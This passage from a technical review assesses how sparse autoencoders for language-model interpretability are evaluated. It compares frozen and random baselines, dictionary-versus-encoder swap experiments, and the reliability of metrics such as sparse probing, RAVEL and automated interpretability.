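Some metrics are noisy, some measure the dictionary and the code together, and some have both faults. RAVEL disentanglement is precise, but its score depends on both the dictionary and the code. Sparse probing with one latent uses only the code, but it is noisy. In the Matryoshka test, the training seed accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in its score and the variant for only 5 per cent. TPP has both faults. sae-probes largely avoids both, and Chanin considers it the most reliable metric he tested.

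He recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, and reporting reconstruction, both kinds of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement. This would make comparisons more reliable, but only reconstruction and RAVEL would measure the dictionary, and both measure it together with the code. A team that chose SAEs by sae-probes alone would not test the atoms at all, which would matter if it planned to steer with them.

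By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs per SAE would reduce noise enough to lower the smallest reliable difference for TPP with 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.03. But more runs can't show whether a low TPP score comes from the coefficients or the atoms, because the calculation uses only their product. Separating their effects requires holding one fixed while changing the other.

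## Can a model score well without learning the true features?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data with known features to test whether an SAE that reconstructs the data well has found those features. They also trained SAEs on language models with either the atoms or the encoder frozen at random values, and compared their benchmark scores with those of ordinary SAEs.

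### High explained variance with few true features

Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each active independently of the others. They chose settings that matched the data. When some features fired more often than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions. The other three types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, despite an explained variance of about 0.71. When all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so an SAE can learn nearly all 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions.

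An SAE can have high explained variance but low recovery because explained variance weights each feature by the variance it contributes, while recovery counts every feature equally. Suppose there are 100 perpendicular features of equal strength. Ten are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, and the other 90 are each active on only 0.4 per cent. An SAE that represented the ten common features perfectly and ignored the rest would recover 10 per cent of the features but have an explained variance of 0.72.

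Korznikov and colleagues also trained the four types, with the same settings, on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated and hierarchical. At an L0 of 100, the mean maximum cosine similarity between true and learned directions was 0.83 for TopK but only 0.38 for Matryoshka, even though Matryoshka's explained variance was 0.84. All four types recovered features better at an L0 of 100 than at 20. About 34 features are active on each input, so this fits the earlier evidence that setting L0 too low does more damage than setting it too high.

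The low Matryoshka score is surprising, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best dictionary MCC on the same benchmark. The two studies measured recovery differently and trained their SAEs with different settings. Recovery may therefore depend heavily on how an SAE is trained, and the 7 to 9 per cent figure is probably not a fixed property of these architectures.

### Freezing one part of an SAE

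The main experiments on real activations used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. On Gemma, the SAEs had 73,728 atoms for activations of 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** both parts learn, but each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
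- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder keeps its random weights, and only the atoms learn.

The random vectors came from either a uniform distribution over directions or a Gaussian with the same covariance as real activations. The main results use whichever worked better for each baseline, which was the Gaussian for the Frozen Decoder and the uniform distribution for the others. The Frozen Decoder's atoms therefore contain some information about the data. With uniform directions, its explained variance on layer 12 of Gemma falls from 0.57 to 0.43.

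The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on that layer, with an L0 of 160. Each entry is the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds. "Causal editing" is the RAVEL disentanglement score.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Sparse probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
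| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.797 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.723 ± 0.031 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.731 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

To measure automated interpretability, Korznikov and colleagues tested 200 latents from each SAE on 100 texts each. Half of the texts activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder 0.88. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, with about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7.

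### What a good score from a frozen SAE means

The Frozen Decoder baseline trains its encoder but not its atoms, so it tests whether a metric requires learned atoms. Sparse probing and automated interpretability don't use the atoms, and the baseline's encoder rows can point along real features even though its atoms do not.

If a feature has direction f, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random atoms in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity with f of only about 0.09. A latent with that atom could still fire exactly when the feature is present, and a probe on the latent would then be perfect. But steering with the atom would be nearly useless, because more than 99 per cent of its squared length lies in directions orthogonal to f.

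A good probing score from the Frozen Decoder therefore shows that probing is not enough to establish that a dictionary contains the true features. The SAE's encoder may still have learned a lot. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large set of random atoms, though they do not claim to have confirmed this.

The Frozen Encoder tests whether scoring well on a metric requires learned inference. Each of its latents responds to a random weighted sum of the activation, which training the atoms cannot change. Its probing score of 0.638 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe picks the best one. Automated interpretability tests randomly chosen latents instead, which may be why the Frozen Encoder does much worse on that metric.

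In probing, random inference scores 0.638, a trained encoder with random atoms scores 0.692, and a fully trained SAE scores 0.721. Training the encoder without learning the atoms therefore achieves roughly two thirds of the full SAE's improvement over random inference, though the spreads are too wide for a precise figure.

Causal editing uses both the encoder and the decoder, and the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder baselines score well below the trained SAE. They still score much higher than the SAE whose atoms Chanin shuffled, which scored 0.29. In each frozen baseline, one part is random but the other is trained to work with it, which is not the case in the shuffled SAE. This adaptation seems to preserve much of the SAE's usefulness for editing.

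### Do the baselines match trained SAEs?

The abstract reports that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These figures combine results from different baselines. The Frozen Decoder scores 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing, so neither matches the trained SAE on both.

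Korznikov and colleagues also tested the differences for statistical significance. They made 30 comparisons for each metric, covering five versions of the baselines, two types of SAE and three layers. Trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

These counts are somewhat unfair to the baselines, because they include the less successful method of drawing random vectors and one JumpReLU run that failed completely. If we keep only the versions used in the main results, trained SAEs are significantly better at probing in 11 of 18 comparisons and at editing in 10 of 18. The editing counts also depend strongly on the baseline. Across all 30 editing comparisons, trained SAEs beat the two fully frozen baselines in 20 of 24, but never significantly beat the Soft-Frozen Decoder.

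With only three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs match. The trained SAE scored 0.721 on probing and the Frozen Decoder scored 0.692. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08, so the trained SAE could be slightly worse or clearly better. The probing test also adds noise. With one latent, Chanin's smallest reliable difference is 0.035 for this test but only 0.004 for sae-probes. Using sae-probes would therefore reduce this noise, but more training seeds would still be necessary.

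Other probing results show a clearer gap between trained SAEs and the baselines. With one latent on layer 19 of Gemma, the trained JumpReLU SAE scores 0.813 and the best baseline scores 0.736, losing about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. With five latents on layer 12, the Soft-Frozen Decoder trails the trained BatchTopK SAE by 0.126. Korznikov and colleagues argue that even groups of latents give trained SAEs little advantage, emphasising the best baseline in each setting, which trails by 3.0 to 7.9 per cent with five latents.

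The editing results on layer 19 and on Llama provide little evidence that either the trained SAEs or the baselines can edit one fact without affecting others. Every SAE there scores between 0.48 and 0.53, except one baseline whose reconstruction failed. With good reconstruction, an edit that changed nothing would also score about 0.5, because it would fail to alter the intended fact but preserve all the others. The scores on layer 12 are high enough to be informative, and the Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE there.

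The work's conclusion is stronger in one version than in another. The abstract of the November 2026 revision concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The International Conference on Machine Learning abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes only that current metrics cannot certify that SAEs have learned meaningful features. The experiments on real activations support the narrower conclusion, because if a metric gives similar scores to good and bad dictionaries, a trained dictionary that scores about the same as a bad one could still be good.

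The same problem affects Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that TopK's better recovery on synthetic data does not carry over to language models. They infer this from Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK SAEs were competitive with the trained version. But the trained TopK SAE might have found many more true features than the frozen baselines without these metrics showing the difference.

### How random is a soft-frozen atom?

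The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to a trained SAE in reconstruction and editing, so it matters whether its atoms are still effectively random. Korznikov and colleagues motivate it with a hypothesis they call lazy training, in which an SAE achieves most of its performance while its weights stay close to their initial values. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most atoms had changed direction only slightly.

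They also calculate the chance that a soft-frozen atom can align with a given feature. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to move up to 37 degrees. An arbitrary direction has less than a one in 10³¹⁵ chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 random starting directions. They conclude that the baseline's good scores must come from combining nearly fixed, random directions.

The calculation rules out perfect alignment, but an atom can be useful without it. Let a be an atom's starting direction and f a feature perpendicular to it, both of length one. The atom can move to

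w = 0.8a + 0.6f

This vector has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, so it satisfies the constraint. Its similarity to the feature has risen from 0 to 0.6. If the start already has a similarity of c with the feature, the highest similarity the atom can reach is

0.8c + 0.6√(1 − c²)

For the closest random start, where c is about 0.09, this is 0.67. Such an atom would narrowly miss the usual matching threshold of 0.7, but it would be much closer to the feature than a random atom would be.

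Several atoms can represent a feature better than one. If four atoms start perpendicular to one another and all move towards f in this way, their sum is 2.4f plus 0.8 times the sum of the four starting vectors. The shared f component adds up faster than the unrelated parts, so the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with f. An SAE with about 160 active atoms per input can include some combinations like this. They could also help with causal editing, because RAVEL's mask can change many coefficients at once.

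The experiments confirm that it matters how far atoms are allowed to move. The table compares BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 that all started from uniformly random atoms. The second column gives the highest similarity an atom can reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Minimum similarity to start | Highest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
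|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Fully training the atoms explains more variance than freezing them, and letting them move by up to 37 degrees achieves 84 per cent of that gain. A limit of 18 degrees, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.95, achieves 62 per cent. Adjustments with this much effect on the reconstruction are hard to dismiss as noise, although Korznikov and colleagues describe them as vanishingly small.

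The causal editing score rises from 0.562 to 0.728 as reconstruction improves, so it responds to learning in the dictionary. It stops rising before the atoms can move freely. Sparse probing shows no such improvement within the limits tested.

### The frozen baseline on satellite data

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) independently applied the Frozen Decoder baseline to a different kind of model. An Earth embedding is a vector that summarises a year of satellite images of a ten-metre square of land. In one set, AlphaEarth, the vectors have 64 dimensions, and the main SAEs had 1,024 atoms, with an average of 16 active.

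The results were similar to those on language models, but the gap in reconstruction was larger. The baseline left 22 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7 per cent for trained SAEs. On a second set of embeddings, Tessera, the figures were 47 and 8.4 per cent.

The baseline did as well as trained SAEs on a measure of how specific the features were. Benson and colleagues counted how many of 20 groups of land types, such as water or cropland, each feature could identify. Among features that could distinguish any land type better than chance, most identified no group, and the share that identified at most one was 89 per cent for the baseline and 88 per cent for a Matryoshka SAE.

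Benson and colleagues attribute this to sparsity. A feature counted as identifying a group if its AUROC was at least 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. If a feature never fires outside a group and fires on a share p of the inputs within it, its AUROC is 0.5 + p/2, so p must be at least 0.3 to meet the threshold. But with 16 of 1,024 features active, an average feature fires on only 1.6 per cent of inputs. Most features will therefore identify few groups or none, regardless of their atoms.

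Trained SAEs had slightly better coverage than the baseline. Under a looser threshold, their features identified 140 land classes, compared with 129, though each figure comes from a single run. Another test used distances between codes to predict where a model of forest height would make large errors. On AlphaEarth, an untrained random sparse code improved these predictions as much as the SAE did. On Tessera, it gave about a third of the SAE's improvement.

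However, sparsity does not always make random features specific. *SAE-Audit* (2026) compares an SAE with random directions that have no trained encoder, keeping the 24 largest activations per token in both cases. A language model wrote passages to match the name of each feature. Random directions and individual neurons were active on 36 to 66 per cent of passages written for other features, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the SAE's features. This suggests that the trained encoder contributes to the Frozen Decoder's good scores, although the models, data and tests all differ.

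### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some models had their trained weights, some had their initial weights, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

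A judge model saw texts with some tokens marked and used a description of each latent to decide whether the marks showed where the latent had fired. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped across layers. Explained variance was often similar. The trained and random models both received each token as a consistent vector. As a control, Heap and colleagues removed that consistency by replacing each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the judge's score fell to near chance.

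A simple calculation shows why this may be enough. Suppose the inputs to a layer are already sparse combinations of features, x = Dz. A random linear layer with weights W turns them into

Wx = (WD)z

The random layer changes the dictionary from D to WD but leaves the code z the same, so if the code was interpretable before the layer, it still is afterwards. Transformer layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments Heap and colleagues found signs that random nonlinear layers can preserve this structure or even make activations look sparser.

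These SAEs may therefore have found true features of the random network, and both the dictionary and the inference could be correct, even though the network has learned nothing from language. In Korznikov and colleagues' baselines, the language model has learned its features, but one part of the SAE has not been learned. Both experiments produced high interpretability scores, so a high score does not guarantee that the model's computation or the SAE's atoms were learned.

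Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features of trained and random models. They measured the entropy of each latent's activations across different tokens, which is low when a latent responds to only one or two words. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while in the random models it generally stayed low. For example, one latent in the untrained Pythia-6.9B fired on the word "trainers" in a text about tennis coaching and in another about running shoes. It was easy to predict when this latent would fire, but it did not distinguish the word's two meanings.

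Scores for trained and random models did not always overlap. The gap was wider for Pythia-70M, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretability scores clearly separated trained and random one-layer models. An earlier study of chess-playing transformers also found much more meaningful structure in trained models. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words and concepts are already rare in the input, so a random network can inherit a sparse structure that people find meaningful.

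Comparing atoms between training runs can reveal differences that interpretability scores miss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports high interpretability scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, but their features did not recur when the SAEs were retrained with another seed. On the trained GPT-2, an average atom reappeared in about 75 per cent of other runs. The trained model's features that rarely recurred were also more superficial. Descriptions of 39 per cent of them mentioned substrings, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

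The same test would separate the frozen baselines from trained SAEs, but partly for the trivial reason that freezing keeps atoms at or near their different starting directions. Fully frozen atoms from different seeds would have almost nothing in common. Two soft-frozen atoms with perpendicular starts could both move as far as allowed towards the same feature and still have a cosine similarity of only 0.36. The usual threshold of 0.7 would count them as different atoms, even though both had learned something about that feature.

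## When feature recovery fails, is the dictionary or the inference at fault?

The frozen baselines replaced part of an SAE with something random. To find out which part of a trained SAE causes its errors, researchers can instead replace one part with a better one and measure the improvement. Two studies that swapped parts this way, published fifteen years apart, disagree. The earlier one found that the encoder mattered more than the dictionary, while the later one concluded that the dictionary was at fault.

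### Dictionaries crossed with encoders

Around 2010, sparse coding was producing better features for image recognition than vector quantisation, which describes an input using only its closest atom. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, asked whether the advantage came from better atoms or better codes. They learned dictionaries in seven ways, added two untrained ones, and combined every dictionary with every encoder.

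Their largest experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each dictionary had 1,600 atoms for patches of 6 × 6 pixels, with each patch represented by 108 numbers. The system encoded every patch of an image, averaged the codes over each quarter of the image, and passed these averages to a linear classifier. The table shows the classifier's cross-validation accuracy, in per cent, for six of the dictionaries. The soft threshold is a one-pass encoder that takes each atom's inner product with the input, subtracts a fixed amount and sets negative results to zero.

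| Dictionary | One active atom | Ten active atoms | Sparse coding solver | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 65.8 | 68.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random image patches | 70.1 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (an early type) | 68.8 | 71.5 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Vector quantisation | 71.4 | 76.0 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
| Sparse coding | 70.8 | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, ten atoms | 70.7 | 75.3 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

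Vector quantisation scored 71.4 with its usual encoder, which activates one atom. Sparse coding scored 77.9 when it used the same penalty for training and encoding. But the vector quantisation atoms scored 78.7 with a sparse coding solver as the encoder, so the encoder explains the whole difference between the two methods.

Random patches, which needed no training, scored 79.1 on the test set with the soft threshold, only a point below the best system of the same size. On NORB, a set of cluttered images of toys, random patches with the solver reached 95.0 per cent, compared with 94.1 for atoms learned by sparse coding. On Caltech 101, a set of photographs of objects in 101 categories, the two dictionaries tied at 72.6.

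The soft threshold did worse than the solver on Caltech 101, scoring 64.3 with random patches and 67.7 with sparse coding atoms. Coates and Ng blamed the small number of labels, 30 per class. When they cut the number of labels on CIFAR-10, the solver did better there too. The fixed threshold was also part of the problem, since adjusting it for each input so that exactly 20 coefficients stayed nonzero, much as a TopK encoder does, raised the 67.7 to 70.1.

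Whether the encoder matters more than the dictionary depends partly on which encoders and dictionaries we compare. Most of the variation between encoders comes from the crude one that activates a single atom. Without it, the vector quantisation atoms score between 76.0 and 78.9, a range of 2.9 points. With the solver, all the dictionaries except random noise score between 76.5 and 79.0, a range of 2.5 points. Random noise scores 74.0, so the dictionary matters somewhat. Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only need to cover the region where the data lie, and they expected learning to matter more for small dictionaries.

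### Why a simple threshold was enough

*Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding* (Denil, 2013) explained the success of the soft threshold by showing that it equals the result of one ISTA step of size 1 from zero, when coefficients cannot be negative. The soft threshold is therefore a rough approximation to sparse coding, though Coates and Ng had treated it as a competing method.

Denil then tested whether more iterations would help, running several solvers for up to 100 iterations with one dictionary of 1,600 atoms. On CIFAR-10, no solver exceeded about 77.5 per cent accuracy. For FISTA and a related solver, accuracy was lower after 100 iterations than after one. That comparison favours the single iteration, because Denil had chosen the penalty to suit a single iteration.

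The one-step codes gave the best image classification but had the highest reconstruction error. Another solver classified images less accurately with the settings that gave the lowest reconstruction error. A linear classifier evidently does not need an accurate code, so good classification accuracy from a simple encoder is weak evidence that the encoder has found the right features.

### Three codes from one SAE dictionary

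Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested feature recovery on synthetic data with known features. Each input usually had ten active features, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions. In one setting, 100 features shared 47 dimensions.

They also held some combinations of features out of the training data. Whenever feature 1 was active in training, the other active features came from the first half of the list. In the test, feature 1 was always active and the others came from the second half. Every feature appeared in training, so only the combinations were new. A classifier then used the codes to decide whether feature 1 had a strength above 0.5. An encoder that had learned to recognise feature 1 partly by the features that usually appeared with it would do badly.

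As an upper bound, Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true dictionary, which they call the oracle. They also ran DL-FISTA, a version of the classical alternation that uses FISTA to compute codes while learning its own dictionary. For each trained SAE, they then computed three codes with the same dictionary:

- the code from the SAE's own encoder
- the code FISTA finds when it starts from zero
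- the code FISTA finds when it starts from the encoder's code.

With the dictionary fixed, every local minimum of FISTA's objective is a global minimum, so both starting points should lead to the same result, and after 100 iterations they did. Starting from the encoder's code helped slightly when FISTA ran for only one to ten iterations, mainly for TopK.

For most SAEs, all three codes had a code MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4. DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 when it learned a good dictionary, and the oracle did well at every scale from 50 to 10,000 features. On the held-out combinations, the classifier was about 97 per cent accurate with the oracle's codes. With up to 500 features, it was 92 per cent accurate with DL-FISTA's codes, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over that probe at any scale.

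The dictionary's atoms explain much of the failure. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true directions, and most SAEs levelled off lower. With 5,000 features, neither method found the right directions, and similarities were only about 0.2 to 0.35. By 10,000 features, DL-FISTA's code MCC had fallen to about 0.3. The atoms had the right lengths throughout, so the errors were in their directions.

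Improving the dictionary also improved the codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues took a TopK SAE's dictionary in the 100-feature setting and continued training it with DL-FISTA. Code MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. DL-FISTA took about 50 rounds to reach the same level from a random dictionary.

They conclude that the dictionary, not the inference, limits feature recovery. Vafaii and colleagues similarly conclude from the experiments that the learned directions limit what better inference can achieve.

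### How much of the verdict holds up

The paper's results section puts the oracle's code MCC at 0.95 or higher, while its conclusion puts it at 0.83 or higher. This may be because the first figure accompanies results on familiar combinations and the second refers to held-out ones. Both are far above what most of the SAEs achieved, so the problem was solvable with the right dictionary.

The evidence that inference hardly matters is weaker. In the main comparisons, FISTA used a penalty of 0.1, while the SAEs had trained with a penalty of 0.0001. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore tried a range of penalties for FISTA. At the best one, with 5,000 features, FISTA raised the code MCC of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle reached 0.95. Most of the error in this setting came from the dictionary, since better inference closed only about a fifth of the gap and replacing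 the dictionary closed the rest. The encoders added to the error, and an appendix reports that FISTA consistently improved on them, especially for held-out combinations.

This split also depends on the order of the swaps. The experiment improves the inference first and then the dictionary, and never pairs a trained encoder with the true dictionary. When O'Neill and colleagues tested that pairing on a smaller problem, a solver still recovered the codes better than the encoder did, so correcting the atoms would probably not remove all of the encoder's errors.

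Some encoder errors have nothing to do with the atoms. In an example with three features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues left one pair of features out of the training data. Even SAEs trained with the true codes as targets failed on that pair. Adding a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder made recovery nearly perfect on the pairs seen in training. The encoder still assigned every input from the new pair to one of those pairs, while FISTA recovered all three features.

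The claim that more data does not close the amortisation gap needs a similar qualification. With 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 to 100,000 inputs. TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at a code MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. DL-FISTA rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 with only 1,000 inputs. But DL-FISTA had its own dictionary, so the remaining difference comes from both bad atoms and bad inference and is not strictly an amortisation gap.

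The failures with thousands of features may come largely from a shortage of data. These runs used 5,000 training inputs with ten active features each, so each feature appears in about 500 inputs when there are 100 features, but in only about ten when there are 5,000. Each feature also appears ten times in the smallest training set of the 100-feature experiment, where DL-FISTA's code MCC was only about 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues call scalable dictionary learning the key open problem, but they did not test whether more data would solve it with 5,000 features.

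The support measurements have a different weakness. With 5,000 features, the TopK SAE activated the right number of latents, but only 3 per cent of them were correct. The paper treats this as a test of the encoder, but the measurement matches latents to features by their atoms, as firing F1 does on SynthSAEBench. Bad atoms can therefore make even a good encoder seem to select the wrong features.

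### Other dictionaries for language models

Experiments on real activations have to rely on indirect scores, such as reconstruction error. The cleanest comparison changes the inference method and keeps the dictionary fixed. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, orthogonal matching pursuit had 15 to 25 per cent lower reconstruction error than the trained encoder with the same dictionary. Two other solvers achieved only part of that reduction, although they usually do well on ideal sparse data. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this to activations that are not exactly sparse in the learned dictionary. Comparing an encoder with a poorly chosen solver can therefore understate the encoder's errors.

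Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared DL-FISTA with a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries of 16,384 atoms and eight text classification datasets. A classifier trained on DL-FISTA's codes was 95.79 per cent accurate on average, compared with 94.63 for the TopK SAE and 95.62 for the activations themselves. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 points. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA averaged 92.38, and the SAE and the activations both averaged 92.21.

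These results show that solvers are practical at this size, but not whether the dictionary or the inference is at fault, because DL-FISTA changes both. Running FISTA on the TopK SAE's atoms would have separated the two effects. The test also uses familiar kinds of text, so it provides little evidence about new combinations of features. The Pythia models trained on only 50,000 tokens, while public SAEs typically use hundreds of millions.

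Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tried a method for language models that is close to Coates and Ng's random patches. Every atom in an ITDA dictionary is an actual activation, scaled to length one. The algorithm goes through the training data and tries to reconstruct each activation with matching pursuit. If the error exceeds a threshold, it adds that activation to the dictionary.

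ITDA needs about 1 per cent of the data and training time of an SAE. On the Pythia models, it generally reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B it did much worse than SAEs. Google DeepMind's dictionary of random directions did very badly even with a solver. Atoms drawn from real data therefore seem much better than random ones, as they were on CIFAR-10, although the language model experiments used different models.

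Each ITDA atom is labeled with the prompt and token that produced it, but the label may not match what the atom responds to. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, one atom came from the word "surprising" and responded to expressions of surprise. Another came from a passage about homework help, and its label did not show whether it represented the highlighted word or the subject of the passage.

ITDA also changes both the dictionary and the inference. Leask and colleagues left out two SAEBench metrics, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, because they considered the metrics' assumptions about the decoder invalid for ITDA. They also warned against comparing sparse probing scores directly, partly because matching pursuit can produce negative coefficients.

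K-SVD, a classical method, learns its atoms instead of copying them from the data. It computes codes with a pursuit method and then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the inputs whose codes use that atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and replaces the atom with the direction that best fits what is left. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) described such methods as unable to scale to large language models.

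*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) overcame this by processing the data in batches and updating many atoms in parallel. Learning 4,096 atoms from 2.6 million Gemma-2-2B activations took about 8 minutes, compared with an estimated 30 days for ordinary K-SVD. Across six SAEBench metrics, except for automated interpretability, DB-KSVD beat ReLU SAEs on nearly everything and was generally competitive with newer SAEs.

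Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods may score alike because both are close to the best possible result, which would mean that SAE training already finds good dictionaries. But the metrics may not capture the differences between the dictionaries, as Korznikov and colleagues' results with frozen baselines suggest for some metrics. The dictionaries do differ in at least one way, since DB-KSVD's 4,096-atom dictionaries contained many near-duplicates when few atoms were active per input.

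### Why the two verdicts differ

Coates and Ng measured classification, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues mainly measured the recovery of individual features. A wrong dictionary can badly hurt recovery without hurting classification. Suppose f and g are perpendicular features whose strengths vary independently and by the same amount, and the dictionary contains (f + g)/√2 and (f − g)/√2 instead. Each coefficient then mixes both strengths. Adding the two coefficients and dividing by √2 gives the strength of f exactly, so a linear classifier loses nothing. But the similarity of the atoms to the true directions and the code MCC both fall to 0.71.

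In an extreme case reported by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with 10,000 features, a linear readout trained on the true strengths had a code MCC of only 0.07. Its output for feature 1 still separated strong from weak activations of that feature with an AUROC of about 0.93.

An experiment by Valentin and colleagues shows the same effect when only the dictionary changes. They trained DB-KSVD and a TopK SAE on the image model DINOv2, then computed the codes for both with matching pursuit. When a classifier could use only one latent to recognise each class of image, the SAE's dictionary was better by 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points. With five latents, its lead was only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Coates and Ng's classifier could use 12,800 numbers, so it could easily compensate for atoms that mixed several features.

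The ranking reversed on reconstruction, where DB-KSVD's dictionary explained 2 to 8 points more variance. This may be partly because DB-KSVD had trained with matching pursuit and the SAE had not. The probing result, in turn, may favour the SAE, since about half of DB-KSVD's coefficients were negative, compared with 5 per cent of the SAE's. An atom with coefficients of both signs may represent two opposite things, which would make it a poor detector for a single class. Even a shared solver may therefore suit one dictionary better than the other.

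The number of atoms also matters. Coates and Ng used nearly 15 atoms per dimension, and their method did not need any atom to match a particular feature. A patch was likely to have a few similar atoms nearby, and a larger dictionary covered the space more densely. Increasing the number of atoms from 1,600 to 6,000 raised test accuracy from 79.4 to 81.5 per cent for vector quantisation with the soft threshold.

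Recovery is stricter than reconstruction because every true feature needs its own atom, and copying examples from the data cannot provide one if every example has several active features. If an activation is the sum of ten perpendicular features of equal strength, its cosine similarity with each of them is only 0.32. A dictionary of such activations could reconstruct the data well without containing any true feature. This may limit ITDA too, although its reconstruction scores would not show it.

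Finally, the result of a swap depends on how wrong the original dictionary was. All of Coates and Ng's dictionaries except random noise were good enough for their task, so a better one could improve the results only slightly. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments include a good dictionary and bad ones. The last three columns of the table give code MCC.

| SAE | Similarity of atoms to true directions | Own encoder | FISTA, same dictionary | FISTA, true dictionary |
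|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 100 features | 0.93 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.87 | at least 0.95 |
| ReLU and JumpReLU, 5,000 features | 0.2–0.35 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.95 |

For the TopK SAE, most of the improvement comes from changing the inference, and correcting the dictionary adds little. The reverse is true for the other SAEs. The size of the TopK gain is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments, and the 0.87 is for held-out combinations while the encoder's score is for familiar ones. Still, about half of the latents that the encoder activated were wrong, and the atoms are too accurate for the dictionary to explain most of the encoder's errors.

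It is unclear whether a dictionary this good is possible at a larger scale. According to the paper's text, TopK's advantage disappears as the number of features grows, but according to a figure caption, the similarity stays above 0.9 at every scale. If the caption is right, the conclusion that the dictionary is at fault would not apply to TopK SAEs, even with thousands of features.

Nobody can fill in the table's second column for a language model, so if a solver gets a lower reconstruction error, that does not show which row an SAE resembles.

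## Is it right to judge the two apart?

Swapping an SAE's dictionary or encoder for a better one is informative only if the two can have separate faults. This is open to doubt, because people train the two together and usually use them together.

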